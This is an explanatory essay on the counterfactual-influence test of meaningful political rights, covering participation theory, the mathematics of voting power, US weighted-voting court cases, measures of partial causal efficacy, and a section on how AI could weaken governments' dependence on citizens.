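# Counterfactual influence as a test of meaningful political participation

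## What the test says and what problem it answers

Political rights such as a vote, a veto or an appeal give people a formal part in the decisions that bind them. But such a right can exist in law and change nothing, because officials would have done the same whatever its holders did with it. The counterfactual-influence criterion is a proposed way to tell these empty rights from real ones. Under this criterion, a political right is meaningful only if exercising it differently would change important outcomes. The test is called counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened had people chosen otherwise.

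*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes a 1960s public meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, that is a fair example of empty participation. The local anti-poverty agency had called residents together to consult them on a grant application to Model Cities, a federal program for poor neighborhoods. When residents asked why they had had no part in writing it, the agency's director answered that it was only a request for planning money and that they would be deeply involved later. Because the residents were plainly unhappy, he then held a vote on each component, asking, for example, who was for and against a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favors motherhood. Everyone present could vote, but nothing in Arnstein's account suggests that a different result would have bound the agency to anything.

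Under this criterion, participation must make a difference to the outcome, and the outcome must matter. A right to participate can meet one condition without the other. A right to decide the color of a hospital waiting room meets only the first, because the color is trivial. A vote on whether the hospital stays open concerns something serious, but it makes no difference if the authority has already decided.

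### The choices any version must make

A one-sentence statement of the criterion leaves much unspecified, and whether a given right passes can depend on how one fills the gaps. To distinguish the possibilities, suppose a town council of five members decides by majority whether to keep the town's only clinic. The mayor, who carries out decisions, may ignore the result.

The different choice in the test could be one person's or a group's. If the council votes 3–2 to keep the clinic and the mayor complies, each of the three members in the majority is decisive, meaning that her different choice, with all others held fixed, would have changed the outcome. Had the vote been 5–0, nobody would have been decisive, and on an individual reading all five members would have lost their meaningful vote simply by agreeing. The political theorist Emilee Chapman objects to this reading in the case of elections,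 writing in *The Efficacy of Voting* (2014) that it would be strange to call voting ineffective just because a sizeable majority prefers one candidate.

The group-level test avoids the oddity by varying many choices at once. Three of the five members could have closed the clinic by switching their votes, so the 5–0 vote passes. If the mayor ignores the council, all five could switch without changing the clinic's fate, so the vote fails. The test therefore distinguishes members whose individual votes are weak because they share power from members who have no power to share. However, it can hide a member who never has any influence. Arnstein describes agencies that put a few hand-picked poor people on a board while the established elite kept most of the seats. If two such members face three who always vote together, the board can pass the test even though those two never affect its decisions.

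Once the votes are in, one can say who was decisive, but beforehand one can only give the probability that a member will be. Suppose the other four members of a five-member committee each vote either way with probability one half, independently. Six of the sixteen equally likely patterns are two-two splits, so the fifth member decides the vote with probability 6/16, or 0.375, the figure that Econlib, an economics website, gives for a committee of this size. Voting power, a measure of how much a voter can affect outcomes under a given voting rule, is usually a probability of this sort.

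The member's influence also depends on whether the mayor carries out the council's vote. If she does so on a random half of occasions, and otherwise does what she already intended, the member's chance of changing the clinic's fate falls to 0.1875. If she carries out only the votes she already agrees with, it falls to zero. For example, if she wants the clinic closed, she will close it however the council votes. On the same assumptions, her action would still match the council's vote half the time, so someone who only counted matches would conclude that she often follows the council. Chapman has this kind of case in mind when she requires election results to be "counterfactually robust", because voters do not decide an election if the ruling party will accept the result only if it wins.

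A version of the criterion must also settle whether it concerns the actual use of a right or the capacity to use it. Suppose one member stays at home, the other four split two to two, and a tie closes the clinic. She exercised no influence, but she could have saved the clinic by turning up. Capacity seems the better reading for a test of rights, since people may leave their rights unused. But they must really have that capacity. Arnstein also describes a Model Cities meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, where elected citizen representatives discussed where to put six small playgrounds. The neighborhood was half black and half white, and the plan gave four playgrounds to the white part. When black representatives pointed this out, a city official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot, which most residents did not follow, and the meeting endorsed the plan. Federal observers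 knew that the available money would have allowed a fairer division. The representatives could have voted the plan down, in the sense that no rule stopped them. For this reason, Chapman adds the conditions that ordinary people must be able to vote without fear or great sacrifice and to grasp roughly how votes turn into results.

Finally, one can vary either the votes people cast or the preferences they hold. Suppose the mayor throws away the council's ballots but talks privately with each member and then does what most of them want. Changing the ballots would not affect the outcome, but changing what the members want would. Their right to vote is empty, even though they have influence by another route. The reverse also happens. Arnstein reports that in survey after survey poor mothers put playgrounds at the top of their wishes, most of them without knowing what else was possible. They assumed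 that a small request might at least get them something. She thought playgrounds might not have ranked so high if the mothers had known that free prepaid health insurance was an option. A city that built the playgrounds would have been responding to the mothers' answers and only loosely to what they wanted. Whoever drew up the options had agenda control, the power to settle which questions and options people get to decide at all, and a test that varies only the ballots will miss it. Chapman's requirement of a meaningful choice addresses part of this problem. For example, it rules out an election between two candidates who are both puppets of the same hidden ruler.

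### Where the idea comes from

Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation in the federal administration of Model Cities, and she complained that people used the phrase "citizen participation" for very different things. Her ladder sorts them into eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the final plan. Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, do not count as participation, because their purpose is to educate or "cure" the people taking part. Informing, consultation and placation are tokenism, because people may hear, speak and advise, but those in power keep the right to decide. Citizens can bargain with officials or hold the majority of seats only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. These upper rungs differ from the lower ones in giving citizens what Arnstein calls "the real power needed to affect the outcome of the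 process."

That is close to the counterfactual-influence criterion, though the two can give different results. Local shopkeepers in Denver overcharged poor residents, and planners assumed the residents needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare checks, and were often the only people in the neighborhood who would. Planners and residents agreed to drop the education program and set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein classifies this as consultation, a low rung on her ladder, even though the residents' input changed the plan. The ladder grades how much power citizens hold, whereas the criterion depends on what would have happened without their input. If the Denver case still seems unsatisfactory, that is presumably because the planners were free to ignore the residents.

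The 1994 Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities obliges states to create the conditions for minorities to participate effectively in public affairs, "in particular those affecting them". The treaty's advisory committee applied a similar standard when it explained what "effectively" means in the Council of Europe's *Commentary on the Effective Participation of Persons Belonging to National Minorities* (2008). It wrote that formal provision is not sufficient and that states should also ensure that participation has "a substantial influence on decisions which are taken". It noted that consultation alone is not enough, and that reserved seats and veto rights have often helped but do not automatically bring real influence.

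The committee also touched on the importance of the issues, arguing that minorities should have a say both on matters of special concern to them and on the general direction of society, since they live in it like everyone else. As a test, however, the Council of Europe standard is loose. The committee declined to define effectiveness in the abstract. It looked at the impact of participation on the minority and on society, and accepted that different parties may see that impact differently. The standard sets no threshold for "substantial influence", and the commentary contains no procedure for working out what a government would have decided without the minority's participation.

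Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None* (2014), treats a political decision as democratic when the process behind it gives everyone subject to it an equal opportunity to influence it, either directly or through the decisions that delegate it to someone else. A stronger version also requires the opportunity to be positive, meaning more than zero. The addition matters because five council members whom the mayor ignores have equal influence even though none of them has any. Because Kolodny specifies an "opportunity", his account concerns the capacity to influence decisions rather than the actual use of that capacity. He also distinguishes influence from correspondence, or congruence, which is agreement between what people want and what is decided, whatever caused it.

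Philip Pettit, who writes in the republican tradition, asks for more. In that tradition, being free means living under nobody else's will, and Pettit thinks a state is legitimate only to the extent that its people control it. In *Democratic influence*, Pettit (2012) says that control requires both influence and a suitable direction, with an equal share for each citizen. The influence has to be "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious", and in *Democratic control*, Pettit (2012) connects these conditions to particular institutions. Influence is individualized because individual citizens can contest decisions. It is unconditioned, or independent of the government's goodwill, because the citizenry is disposed to resist. It is efficacious if its channels are protected from private lobbies and from the distortions of electoral pressure. The Denver residents' influence was conditioned, since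 it lasted only as long as the planners were willing to listen.

Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, gives a rough standard for how effective popular control must be. Any workable system leaves officials some discretion, and every citizen will sometimes lose. Under his "tough-luck test", popular control is sufficient when a citizen who loses, for instance over the zoning of her street, has no reason to resent the decision as the work of a hostile will and can regard it as she would a natural accident. The test is meant for a whole system of government and would be hard to apply to a single right. Two citizens might also disagree about whether the same decision was bad luck.

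No single text appears to state the full counterfactual-influence criterion, which combines ideas from these literatures. Chapman's paper comes nearest. She requires that election results settle a question, that elections be able to change public life substantially, and that voters choose between options with different political results. Together these conditions cover both difference and importance, but they concern only elections and apply to the citizenry as a whole. She also uses "decisive" to describe an election's result, while here it describes a participant. She doesn't say which decisions are important enough, because in her view that depends on each community's shared understanding of how it governs itself. In a later article, *The Distinctive Value of Elections and the Case for Compulsory Voting*, she argues that elections with near-universal turnout make a government's responsiveness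 to all its citizens visible in at least a few concrete decisions. An election could do that well without affecting most of what the government does.

### Why AI makes the question pressing

When a mayor who is free to ignore the council obeys it, she often does so because she needs something from the people it represents. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this point to whole states. Governments have depended on their citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, for officials, and for everyday compliance with the law. That dependence gave rulers a reason to educate people, extend political rights and avoid provoking them, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it may have done more than elections to keep states responsive. They give the example of rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on oil or similar revenue, and so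 can take less notice of them.

AI could weaken this dependence in several ways at once. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, the government can tax them instead of workers. Automated police and armies do not refuse orders. With good enough surveillance, a government could prevent protest, which would also remove the resistance that Pettit's unconditioned influence relies on. Politicians might still sign the laws while AI systems advised them on what to pass, drafted the text and explained what the existing law meant. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible outcome in which people still vote but "the high-level decisions are disconnected from citizens and even politicians." Even if crime were low, public services were excellent and citizens got much of what they wanted, their votes would still fail the criterion.

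The argument rests on history and an imperfect analogy. Rentier states still need human soldiers and officials, so they are at best a mild version of a state that needs neither. It is also unclear whether courts and constitutions could hold a government to election results after it had stopped needing its voters. Still, the argument does establish that the survival of elections would be poor evidence of whether voters still had influence. One would have to know whether different votes would lead to different decisions.

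Governments have begun to promise human control of AI without addressing this. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and said he would seek an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, reported that the institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted human control "at every level" of AI development. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* comes closest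 to defining control when it says that AI does what we want, and that we can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

None of this settles who "we" are. According to the same Associated Press report, President Trump dismissed international guardrails in September, arguing that the only one AI needs is a strong and smart president. If one man directed every AI system, that would be human control in the plain sense of the words, even if nobody else's vote made any difference to it. Burnham did say that elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future, which answers part of the question. But a government in full command of its AI systems gives its citizens control only if their votes would change what it does with those systems.

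## The chance that one vote decides the outcome

Under the strictest version of the counterfactual-influence criterion, a vote is meaningful only if it decides the outcome. This version is appealing because it applies to the individual who holds the right. It also needs no account of how people share in an outcome that none of them decided alone, whereas partial-efficacy and group-level tests try to give one.

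Almost no one passes the counterfactual test when it is applied to finished elections. In 1964 nearly 300,000 voters in Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis, chose 15 members of the state's lower house in a single countywide contest. The U.S. Supreme Court printed the returns in *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971). The Democrats won all 15 seats, although the Republicans took 48.69 percent of the vote. Even so, the weakest winner finished 6,461 votes ahead of the strongest loser, so no single voter was decisive for any seat. Theorists therefore usually ask how likely a voter is to be decisive, judged before anyone has voted.

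### From three voters to a million

The standard measure of the chance that one vote decides the outcome is Penrose-Banzhaf power. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed it in 1946, and John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented it in 1965. With N voters, there are 2ᴺ ways of dividing them into those who vote yes and those who vote no. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (Kirsch 2017) defines a voter's power as the fraction of these divisions in which she is decisive. Counting every division equally amounts to assuming that each voter tosses a fair coin, independently of the others.

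With three voters there are eight divisions. The third voter is decisive in the four where the other two disagree, so her power is one half. For a larger electorate under simple majority, suppose the number of voters, n, is odd, and write the number of other voters as 2m. The remaining voter is decisive exactly when the others split m to m. They can vote in 2²ᵐ ways, and (2m)!/(m! × m!) of these are even splits, so her chance is

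(2m)! / (m! × m! × 2²ᵐ).

Stirling's approximation replaces k! with √(2πk) × (k/e)ᵏ when k is large. Applying it to each factorial reduces the expression to 1/√(πm), which is about √(2/(πn)).

The second column below gives the results for three electorates. The other two columns change the assumption about how people vote.

| Voters | Others toss fair coins (Penrose-Banzhaf) | Others each vote yes with probability 0.51 | Shapley-Shubik |
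|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4998 | 0.33 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.0008 | about 10⁻⁹⁰ | 0.000001 |

Under the coin-toss assumption, a voter among a million has about one chance in 1,250 of deciding the result. The chance is this high because the number of yes votes typically lands within about 500 of half a million, and an exact tie is the most likely total. The chance falls only with the square root of the number of voters, so it is a tenth as large when there are a hundred times as many.

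### What the coin tosses leave out

The third column shows how much the chance of a tie depends on the coin being fair. If each of the million other voters says yes with probability 0.51, the chance of an even split is multiplied by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)^500,000, or 0.9996^500,000. The expected number of yes votes is now 510,000, so a tie would need a shortfall of 10,000, which is twenty times the typical variation. The chance that one vote decides the outcome drops from 0.0008 to about 10⁻⁹⁰, though the rules are the same and opinion has moved by one percentage point. Among 101 voters, the same shift hardly changes the chance.

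But 10⁻⁹⁰ is as artificial as 0.0008, because nobody knows in advance that the probability is exactly 0.51. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.46 and 0.56. The midpoint is still 0.51, but opinion might now be almost evenly divided, which raises the voter's chance of being decisive to about 1 in 100,000.

The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, amounts to assuming complete uncertainty of this kind. In its original form, voters join the yes side one at a time in random order, and a voter's index is the chance that their joining turns a losing side into a winning one. Every order has exactly one such voter, so the chances add up to 1, and equal voters get 1/n each. Kirsch describes an equivalent version in which people vote independently with the same probability of voting yes, and that probability is equally likely to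 take any value from 0 to 1. For a million voters, the Shapley-Shubik and Penrose-Banzhaf indices differ by a factor of about 800. Neither is mistaken, because the Penrose-Banzhaf index applies to people whose opinions have nothing in common, while the Shapley-Shubik index applies to people influenced in the same direction by the same events and arguments.

Kirsch also compares how often voters are on the winning side, which he calls success. If each voter flips a fair coin, a voter's rate of success is one half plus half her chance of being decisive, so in a large electorate she wins barely more than half the time. Under the Shapley-Shubik assumption, she wins about three quarters of the time however large the electorate is, even though her chance of being decisive is smaller. When opinion leans one way, she probably leans with it, so her vote often matches the outcome without influencing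 it.

Both indices measure a priori voting power, which is the power that voters get from the rules alone, before anyone knows their preferences. A voter's chance of being decisive given people's actual preferences can be very different. For example, if three members of a five-member board always vote together, the other two have equal power under the rules but none in practice. A priori power is the natural measure for someone drafting a constitution, who cannot know which factions will form. Someone checking whether an existing right still has any effect would want to account for how people actually vote.

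### Estimates for real elections

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the second kind of power for the 2008 U.S. presidential election. Americans elect the president through their states, so a vote is decisive only if it breaks a tie in the voter's state and that state is necessary for a majority in the Electoral College. For each state, they multiplied the probability that it would be necessary by the probability of a tied vote there if it was. They computed both probabilities a week before the election, from state forecasts based on the latest polls. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a single vote was most likely to matter, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

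About 130 million people voted that year. For a single national vote of that size, the coin-toss formula gives a chance of about 1 in 14,000, which is thousands of times too high. Assuming instead that opinion leans one way by a known amount would give a chance that is too low by a far larger factor.

*On the probability of being decisive* (2012), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, questioned the forecasting method. The blogger, who wrote a book on the ethics of voting, observed that most work on the question reasons from assumed probabilities, while Gelman and his co-authors reason from data. The blogger conceded that Gelman's group might be right, but complained that it had not explained where the older formulas went wrong.

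The philosopher Toby Ord sets a lower limit on the chance that one vote is decisive in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog. He uses only the number of voters and the underdog's probability of winning. He assumes only that the distribution of possible vote shares has a single peak, with results becoming less likely the further they are from it in either direction.

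A short argument gives a limit of this kind. Suppose there are n other voters, with n even, and the most likely tally is a win for the favorite. Then each of the n/2 tallies in which the underdog wins is at most as likely as a tie. Together, these tallies make up the underdog's chance of winning, u, so a tie must have a probability of at least 2u/n. If the most likely tally is a narrow win for the underdog, the same reasoning applied to the favorite's winning tallies gives a limit at least as high. With a million other voters and a 10 percent chance for the underdog, a vote has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of being decisive.

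Ord concludes that the chance can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters unless the election is a foregone conclusion. That explains the 10⁻⁹⁰ figure, since a side expected to trail by 20,000 votes, with almost no uncertainty, has no real chance of winning. His result covers single-level elections, so it does not apply directly to the Electoral College, and it gives a lower bound, whereas Gelman and colleagues gave an estimate. Still, both put a voter's chance of deciding a large, competitive election at roughly 1 in the number of voters. Whether so small a chance could still be worth a great deal, because so much is at stake, is a question about importance weights.

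### Courts and equal decisiveness

In the 1960s the U.S. Supreme Court began requiring legislative districts of equal population, under the slogan "one person, one vote". This requirement was a problem for county boards in New York, where each town had traditionally sent one supervisor whatever its size. Many counties wanted to keep towns as the units of representation, so they turned to weighted voting, in which a supervisor from a larger town casts more votes.

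Banzhaf showed that the number of votes a member casts can be a very poor guide to power. His best-known example was Nassau County, on Long Island. The weights usually quoted for 1964 gave 31 votes to each of the town of Hempstead's two supervisors, 28 to Oyster Bay, 21 to North Hempstead, and 2 each to the cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove. A measure needed 58 of the 115 votes. Any two of the three largest members together had at least 59 votes and could pass it. One of the three and all the smaller members together had at most 56, so the supervisors of North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove could never be decisive. In the 1970 census, those places had about 294,000 residents, a fifth of the county.

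These weights may not describe how the board worked. The county charter capped any town at half of the total vote, and a 1970 ruling put Hempstead's share at 49.6 percent, as quoted in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (2d Cir. 1984). With 31 votes each, Hempstead's two supervisors would have had 53.9 percent. The arithmetic is still right for the weights as quoted.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, accepted Banzhaf's reasoning in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), which concerned weighted voting plans in Washington and Saratoga Counties. The court held that a legislator's power, measured by the mathematical possibility of casting a decisive vote, must roughly match the share of the population she represents. It said a plan would fail, for example, if a legislator who represents 60 percent of the people cast 60 percent of the votes, because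 she would have all the power wherever a simple majority is enough. A plan would also fail if a legislator who represents 5 percent of the people could never cast a decisive vote, because her constituents would have no power. The court rejected both counties' plans because neither county had commissioned a computer analysis to show that its plan avoided such defects.

The Court of Appeals split four to three. In dissent, Judge Breitel objected that nobody had shown the plans to be unfair and that the majority had, unusually, placed the burden of proof on the counties. He also thought the alternatives could be worse. Equal districts might absorb small towns with their own interests, while giving every town a seat without weighted votes might require a board too large to deliberate. He would have struck down only extreme plans, such as one that let a populous town enact or veto legislation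 by itself.

The majority had adopted only half of the theory. A citizen's influence is her chance of deciding who represents her, multiplied by the representative's chance of deciding what the board does. The first chance falls with the square root of the town's population, so a representative's power should grow with that square root to give citizens equal influence. Kingsbury, the largest town in Washington County, had 11,012 residents, and Dresden, the smallest, had 426. *Iannucci* required Kingsbury's representatives to have about 26 times the power of Dresden's, but under the full Penrose-Banzhaf calculation they should have about five times as much.

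Nassau then tried to comply. According to the New York Court of Appeals' 1973 decision in *Franklin v. Krause*, an analyst went through more than 2,000 combinations of votes to find a suitable plan. The board chose one that gave Hempstead's two supervisors 70 of 130 votes but required 71 to pass a measure, so Hempstead always needed an ally. This artificial threshold also gave every member some power. Glen Cove, with 2 votes and 1.8 percent of the population, and Long Beach, with 3 votes and 2.3 percent, each had 5.6 percent of the decisive positions. The court upheld the plan even though Hempstead, with 56 percent of the population, could not pass a measure alone.

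In *Whitcomb v. Chavis*, the U.S. Supreme Court heard an argument that used the index in a different form. Marion County elected 8 state senators and 15 representatives at large, and a voter from Lake County, which was smaller and had fewer seats, argued that this gave Marion's voters too much power. A district with ten times as many people usually gets ten times as many seats. If each resident's chance of deciding any one seat is divided only by the square root of ten, about 3.2, she can expect to cast a deciding vote about 3.2 times as often across ten seats as a voter in a small district with one seat.

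The Court did not dispute the mathematics, but objected that the calculation ignored party, race, past voting and everything else that affects real elections, and so remained theoretical. It wanted, in effect, evidence of counterfactual influence in practice, and noted that nothing in the record suggested that any legislative fight would have come out differently if Marion County had been divided into single-member districts. New York's judges had taken the opposite view in *Iannucci*, saying that practical experience was irrelevant because the only criterion was a legislator's theoretical power.

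Justice Harlan, who wrote separately, thought the majority was inconsistent. He pointed out that counting residents per district also ignores party, race and voting habits, yet the Court had been enforcing equal counts for years. The difference he saw was that probability theory can't be done "on one's fingers." He also showed how unstable the index was. If 300,000 voters each decide by tossing a fair coin, each has a chance of about 0.00146 of being decisive. Harlan calculated that if each instead favors one candidate with probability 50.5 percent, the figure falls by a factor of about a million (the exact factor is nearer three million). If instead 15,000 voters are committed to one side and 10,000 to the other, it falls by a factor of around 10²⁰. He argued that the population differences courts worried about were trivial by comparison. He also didn't think judges should investigate which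 bills would have passed under other arrangements. He could hardly think of a subject less suitable for a federal court, and wanted the courts to leave the field altogether.

The Banzhaf index came up again in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). The board had three citywide members with two votes each and five borough presidents with one vote each, although Brooklyn had more than six times the population of Staten Island. This time the city itself relied on the index, because it made the inequality look smaller.

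The calculation first counted the 552 cases in which some member was decisive. Each borough president accounted for 48 of these, or 8.7 percent, and each citywide member for 104, or 18.8 percent. These percentages are shares of all the decisive positions, not probabilities. The eight members could vote in 256 ways, and a borough president was decisive in 48 of them, or about 19 percent. The calculation then divided each official's share by the square root of the population that official represented, and added up the results for the four officials who represented each citizen. Using the Court's population figures, this gave a Staten Islander about a third more power than a Brooklyn resident. The greatest deviations from the ideal added up to 30.8 percent, compared with 78 percent when the parties compared populations and counted the citywide members.

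The Court chose the population method and struck down the board's structure. It repeated its complaint from *Whitcomb* that the index was unrealistic, and added that the formula did not reflect how the board really worked. The formula did not measure each district's actual power over legislation, which would be "a difficult and ever-changing task". The Court also called the personal right to vote a value in itself. A citizen who may vote for only one representative is shortchanged if voters in a neighboring district of equal population may vote for two, and this is clear without calculating her chance of deciding anything. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result, noted that even a deviation of 30.8 percent was too large.

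In *Jackson v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1993), eight Nassau voters used this decision to challenge their county's weighted voting system in the federal court for the Eastern District of New York. They argued that the Supreme Court had rejected Banzhaf's method and that the county's votes were not proportional to population. The court held that the system violated the Equal Protection Clause, and in 1996 a legislature with 19 districts replaced the board. Other New York counties kept weighted voting. In *Roxbury Taxpayers v. Delaware County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1995), a plaintiff cited both rulings to argue that all weighted voting was unconstitutional, but the federal court for the Northern District of New York disagreed. *Redistricting and Weighted Voting Systems*, a presentation by NYSAC, New York's association of counties, describes a Columbia County board with 23 members and 3,535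 votes, and still cites *Iannucci* to show that making votes proportional to population is not enough.

### What strict decisiveness can and cannot test

The courts' objections have little force against a finding that a voter can never be decisive. That finding doesn't depend on assuming that members vote at random or on guessing how party or race affects their votes. If no combination of the other members' votes lets North Hempstead decide the result, no change in political opinion will either. An enforcer could check this from the voting rule alone, and the vote of a member who failed the test would clearly be meaningless.

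Passing a test that asks only whether a vote could ever be decisive means much less than failing it. Under the weights that Nassau adopted in 1982, Glen Cove had 6 of 108 votes, and a measure needed 65 to pass. Glen Cove was decisive in only one of the 32 ways the other five members could vote, when Hempstead's presiding supervisor, Oyster Bay and Long Beach voted yes and Hempstead's other supervisor and North Hempstead voted no. If Hempstead's two supervisors always voted the same way, Glen Cove's vote would never change the outcome, but Glen Cove would still pass the test.

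The test could instead require a minimum probability, but it is hard to see where to set it. If the minimum were 1 in 10,000, a voter in an electorate of a million would pass on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure but fail on the Shapley-Shubik measure. If it were 1 in a million, every American voter in 2008 would have failed, even in the four states where one vote was most likely to decide the outcome, although that election changed which party held the White House. A minimum low enough for those voters to pass would be a very weak requirement in a council of five.

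Any such minimum is also harder to meet in a larger electorate. When countries gave women the vote, they roughly doubled the number of voters. This cut each man's chance of being decisive by about 29 percent on the coin-toss model and by about half on the Shapley-Shubik measure. Yet the men's votes were still meaningful, and governments now had to answer to about twice as many people. The strict test measures only the loss to each man, because it changes one vote at a time and holds all the others fixed.

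## Contributing to an outcome without deciding it

Suppose three people vote on a proposal by simple majority, and all three support it. None of them is decisive, because the proposal would still have passed 2–1 if any one of them had opposed it. Yet their votes alone brought about the outcome, so a person must be able to help cause an outcome without being decisive for it. Arash Abizadeh, in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, compares such voters to two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Neither is decisive, because the other's bullet would have killed the victim anyway, but each plainly played a part in the killing.

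Philosophers call such outcomes overdetermined because they had more causes than they needed. Almost all election results are overdetermined. One way to repair the strict test is to count partial efficacy, the degree to which someone who was not decisive helped cause the outcome. The other is to use the group-level test, which varies many people's choices at once.

### Sharing out the credit

In *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) give a decisive voter a partial efficacy score of 1 and a voter on the losing side a score of 0. For any other voter, they move each supporter of the outcome to the other side, one at a time, and keep the cases in which the outcome stays the same. They then calculate the voter's score in each of those cases and take the average.

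The voters in the 3–0 vote are Ann, Ben and Cleo. If Ben switches sides, the vote becomes 2–1 and Ann is decisive, so she scores 1. The same happens if Cleo switches. If Ann switches, she is on the losing side and scores 0. Her average is 2/3, and so is everyone else's.

A 5–0 vote takes two rounds. Moving one supporter to the other side makes it 4–1, and still nobody is decisive. Moving a second makes it 3–2, and the three remaining supporters are all decisive. A supporter in a 4–1 vote remains on the winning side in three of the four possible 3–2 votes, so she scores 3/4. A supporter in a 5–0 vote remains on the winning side in four of the five possible 4–1 votes, so she scores 4/5 × 3/4, or 3/5. In any simple majority vote with equal voters, the fractions cancel in this way, and each supporter's score is the number of votes needed to win divided by the number of supporters, which is 6/11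 for an 11–0 vote.

Abizadeh and Vetta (2024) also interpret the procedure as a random walk. If supporters leave at random, a voter's score is the chance that she is still there when the outcome comes to depend on her. Her voting power is her average score across all possible combinations of votes, weighted by how likely each combination is. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) calls this her expected efficacy and contrasts it with the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, which is her probability of being decisive. If three voters each decide by tossing a coin, a voter's expected efficacy is 2/3 and her probability of being decisive is 1/2.

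The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern had already proposed a simpler score in *Responsibility and Blame*. They define a voter's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before her vote became decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five others must switch to make it 6–5, so each of the eleven has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. The two scores agree when one vote decides the result, but they can differ greatly when the margin is wider.

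| Result | Recursive Measure's score for a winning voter | Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 5–0 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 11–0 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1001–0 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| 600,000–400,000 | 0.83 | 0.00001 |

The two scores differ because Chockler and Halpern count how many people must switch, while the Recursive Measure depends on what proportion of the supporters would remain. In the election with a million voters, 99,999 supporters, or only a sixth of the winning side, would have to switch before another supporter became decisive. The Recursive Measure therefore gives a voter on the winning side a higher score than a member of a unanimous committee of three, whereas Chockler and Halpern's formula gives her a score 50,000 times lower than the committee member's.

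Chockler and Halpern's score is closer to the counterfactual-influence criterion, since it reflects how far the outcome was from depending on the voter. But it isn't a probability. Five members switching their votes might be quite likely on a committee whose members often change their minds, and impossible on one whose members take orders from a party.

A more serious problem with the Recursive Measure as a test of whether a vote is meaningful is that, if officials obey the count, it gives the same average credit whether or not the result was ever in doubt. In a simple majority vote, the winners' scores always add up to the number of votes needed to win. Six winners with a score of 1 have the same total as eleven winners with a score of 6/11. With an odd number of voters, the average score across the whole electorate is therefore always just over one half, whether the election was a near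 tie or 99 percent of people backed the ruling party, as they always do. The measure does give everyone zero if officials ignore the vote, because then no number of switches makes anyone decisive.

### Causes, credit and reasons to vote

Lawyers dealt with overdetermination long before these measures existed, because a wrongdoer could escape blame by pointing to another wrongdoer. *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* (Nick, 2021) takes a test that the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for such cases and applies it to elections. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. In one of Wright's examples, seven people each release one unit of pollution at the same time, and five units are enough to injure someone. No single unit was necessary, since the other six were more than enough.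 But any five units form a sufficient set, and removing one would make that set insufficient. All seven polluters therefore count as causes.

In an 11–0 vote, any six votes form a sufficient set of this kind, so all eleven voters are causes of the result. The test determines only whether a voter is a cause, though the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have used it to define degrees of causation. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern also counts all eleven as causes and describes Wright's test as perhaps the closest legal counterpart to his own definition.

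If five units of pollution arrive first and do the damage, Wright does not count the two that arrive later as causes. Alvin Goldman, in *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999), argues that votes counted after one side has already won are different, because elections by convention treat all votes as simultaneous. In the U.S. Congress, for example, a roll call continues to the end even when the result is already clear. On his view, everyone who votes for the winner is a partial cause of the victory, however large the margin. Goldman argues that citizens therefore have reason to vote for good candidates even when their votes are unnecessary, since they are morally responsible for outcomes they help to cause.

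Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, gives credit only to the votes that settled the outcome. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2014) illustrates his view with a candidate who wins 6,000 of 9,999 votes. Since 3,999 people voted for the opponent, 4,000 votes would have been enough, and each supporter's vote has a two-thirds chance of being among the 4,000 that settled the outcome. The Recursive Measure would give each supporter 5/6, because it moves surplus supporters to the other side instead of leaving them out.

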